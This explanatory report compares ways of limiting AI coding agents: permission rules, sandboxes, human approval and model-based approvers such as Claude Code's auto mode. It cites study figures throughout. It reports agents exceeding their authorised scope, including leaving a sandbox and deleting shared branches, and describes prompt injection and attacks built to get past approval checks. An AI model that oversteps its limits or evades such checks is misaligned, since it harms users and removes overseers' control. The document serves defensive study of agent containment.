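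When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, they caught 87% of the risky code. A rule against deleting important configuration files covered only the files mentioned in its examples. Another rule, meant to prevent spills, banned all pouring, even to water a houseplant. AgentSpec gives conflicting figures for the household robot. It reports a recall of 71%, which would mean that the model's rules missed 29% of the risky tasks, but in the same passage it reports that they stopped 95.56% of them.

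The table compares the two kinds of author in the three tests that report both on the same measure.

| Test | No rules | Rules written by a model | Rules written or reviewed by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent: successful attacks on AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Progent: successful attacks on ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% | 0% |
| AgentSpec: driving scenarios that end in a violation | 8 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

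The last column overstates how well people usually write policies. Researchers who knew the benchmark wrote these policies, and for AgentDojo, Shi and colleagues assumed a highly security-conscious reviewer who would refuse, for example, to allow payments to just anyone. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies and that people make mistakes when writing them. However, a model can write a new policy for every request, which would be impractical for a person.

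The wording of a rule also affects how well a model applies it. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested 23 models as judges of tool calls, with and without examples of what each rule does and does not cover. With the examples, every model caught a larger share of violations, by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points. One model interrupted 30.6% of harmless actions without the examples and 4.8% with them. Beno works for a company called Agent Approve, and the tool calls were synthetic, so the size of the gain may differ in real use.

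### When one tool can do almost anything

How well a rule that allows or denies a tool by name limits an agent depends on what the tool can do. Denying `send_payment` prevents payments if no other tool can make one. Allowing `shell` permits nearly anything the computer can do, including sending a payment through a bank's website. A rule for `shell` therefore has to cover the tool's arguments too, and even that may not be enough.

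*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to clear out old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes the usual command, `make clean && make`. A file in the project determines what `clean` deletes, which is the build folder in one project but the source code and its history in another. A rule or reviewer that sees only the command has to treat both cases alike.

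The Caper system runs a command first and decides afterwards whether to keep its changes. It saves a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the command with the network switched off, and records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted. A language model then compares these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason.

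Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command runs a tool that destroys a protected file. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Six existing systems, including Claude Code's auto mode, let the tool destroy the file in 35% to 94% of the dangerous tasks. Another system, Caper, did so in 7.8% and blocked only 1.0% of the safe twins. An approver that reads only the request and the command cannot tell a dangerous task from its safe twin, so it can block more of the dangerous tasks only by blocking more of the safe ones.

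On a broader set of 682 tasks, the gap was smaller: harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper and in 14.8% to 21.2% with the other systems. Each system ran each task once. Caper also cannot undo anything that leaves the container, so it keeps the network off. This rules out commands meant to change something elsewhere.

A sandbox avoids the need to predict a command's effects. The sandbox in Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) limits which folders and network addresses any script started by a command can reach. Anthropic considers both limits necessary because an agent with unrestricted network access could send out files it is allowed to read, and one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox.

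Lists of permitted addresses have the same weakness as lists of permitted tools. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a sandbox that let Claude connect to Anthropic's own servers because the product needs that connection. Those servers also accept file uploads to any customer's account. The sandbox worked as designed, but an outside researcher reported that files could leave that way. Anthropic now treats permitting an address as permitting everything that can be done through it, and allows only requests that carry the session's own credentials.

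### People approve almost everything

If a rule refers a call to a person, the limit depends on how carefully that person reviews the call. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too, so these rates don't prove that users were careless. However, the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they read plans more closely than prompts.

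In a controlled study, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They refused about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught only six that the check missed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

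The testers were not working on their own code and risked nothing, so developers protecting real projects may do better. Anthropic also sells the product that performed best. But independent evidence supports the same conclusion. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt did not give the user enough information to judge. For instance, a user who approves `python3 setup.py` approves whatever that script contains.

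Many users also write rules that remove permission prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can run any other command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed.

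There are two ways to ask people for permission less often. One is a sandbox, which lets the agent work freely inside fixed limits. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut the number of permission prompts by 84%. The other is to let a model answer the prompts.

### Letting a model approve

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews Claude's actions, except for ordinary file reads and edits inside the project. It receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls but not Claude's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decisions. It also doesn't receive the results of tool calls, so instructions planted in those results don't reach it.

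The check has two stages. A quick first pass blocks anything that looks doubtful, and the model then reasons about only those cases.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Simulated data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

"Overeager" actions are those where Claude went beyond the user's request while trying to help, such as deleting shared branches when asked to tidy up. The second stage makes the check far less annoying but more than doubles the share of these actions that get through, to 17%. That figure is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it.

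Anthropic later worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, on attacks designed to get past the check, and reduced the miss rate on them from 12% to 7%. Auto mode did much worse in the tests by Wu and colleagues, because the harm was hidden in files that the check did not see. Their version also used an OpenAI model as the checker, so the result does not exactly measure how Anthropic's product performs.

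Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems. But few users review carefully, and auto mode has spread quickly. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans in August 2026, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes a later version in which it is the default on every plan. In October, Anthropic announced that it would also become the default in most Claude apps for Pro, Max and Team users.

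### What agents do after a denial

A blocked agent can stop, ask for permission or look for another allowed way to finish the task, and the designer can influence which it does. *AC4A* (2026) describes an access-control system with one mode in which the agent asks the user for the missing permission and another in which a model grants it automatically and the agent tries again. The second mode is convenient, but *AC4A* warns that planted instructions could manipulate the model that grants permissions.

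In auto mode, each denial includes an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three denials in a row or 20 in a session, the system hands control to a person, or ends the session if nobody is there. Letting the agent retry makes mistaken blocks tolerable, since most lead to only a single retry. It also gives an agent pursuing a harmful result several chances to get past a check that sometimes fails.

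Models differ in how they respond when a tool refuses a request. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) gave agents questions that the available documents could not answer. When the search tool refused and explained why, three agents declined to answer 83.7% of the time, up from 24.4% with an ordinary search tool. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, which were more capable, still answered nearly every question, and their rate of declining rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%. These refusals concerned missing information, so the same models might respond differently to a ban.

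*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) tested a ban by having a server display a notice that told agents not to continue, although nothing prevented them. Claude Code stopped even when told in its prompt that the server's owner had authorised the task, because it treated the server's notice as more authoritative. The task was only to check free disk space, so stopping did little harm.

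Agents may also pick an allowed tool that does not fit the request. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) compared telling models which tools they may use with hiding the others from them, and included 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. On these requests, a Qwen model correctly called no tool 35% of the time when told the rules and 86% of the time when the forbidden tools were hidden. A Llama model did so 13% and 29% of the time, so it usually called a tool even when the forbidden ones were hidden. A permitted call can still do damage when it serves no purpose.

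### Should the limit lie outside the model or in its training?

Those who favour enforcing rules outside the model argue that training only makes bad actions unlikely. Anthropic reports that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time in one benchmark, but that the rate rose to 5% to 6% when the attacker could adapt and try 100 times. Training also gives little protection when the harmful request comes from the user. In an internal exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a prompt with a harmful step hidden in it, and Claude carried out that step in 24 of 25 runs. A limit on file access or network connections would have blocked the step however Claude interpreted the request.

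*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compares a gate with a written rules file, the kind developers leave in a project for coding agents to read. Three agents worked on tasks that offered them forbidden shortcuts. In 90 steps behind the gate, agents tried to take a shortcut five times, three times without the rules file and twice with it, and the gate blocked every request. Without the gate, such requests reached the test server in 7 of 45 runs. Because of a scripting error, Dhuri tested the rules file on these tasks only behind the gate, so these runs can't show whether the file changes what agents do without the gate. A separate set of tasks had no gate and tempted agents to add an unnecessary software package. No agent added it in 15 runs with the rules file or in 15 runs without any file.

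The argument for training is that nobody can list every harmful action. When auto mode starts, it sets aside users' rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code, but Anthropic says of its list of such rules that "any list will inevitably be incomplete". The passport email in the NOMOS test broke no rule. Anthropic also reports that Claude models have exceeded their authorised scope to complete a task, in some cases by leaving a sandbox. It expects more capable models to make fewer mistakes but to be better at finding routes that no one thought to forbid. An agent trained to stay within the purpose of a request could avoid such routes without a rule for each one.

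An evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs measured how often planted instructions succeeded with and without automated permission checks. Against Anthropic's latest models, they succeeded in 0.09% of attempts without checks and in none with auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they succeeded in 19.03% of attempts without checks and 5.83% with OpenAI's automated reviewer. On these attacks, the difference between the models mattered more than the reviewer. The comparison is rough, since Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model. The evaluation also doesn't test a fixed limit such as a sandbox, because both reviewers are models that can make mistakes.

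Permission rules and the agent's own training can also work together. Progent reduced the attack success rate for Claude Sonnet 4, which already resisted most attacks, from 6.8% to 0.5%. Fixed limits are the better choice for irreversible harms that a designer can specify in advance, such as deleting a company's only backup. Training may be the only protection against harms that no one has foreseen. But if developers train an agent with the limits already in place, it may learn to favour situations where the limits restrict it less, as reward-maximising agents can under any constraint.
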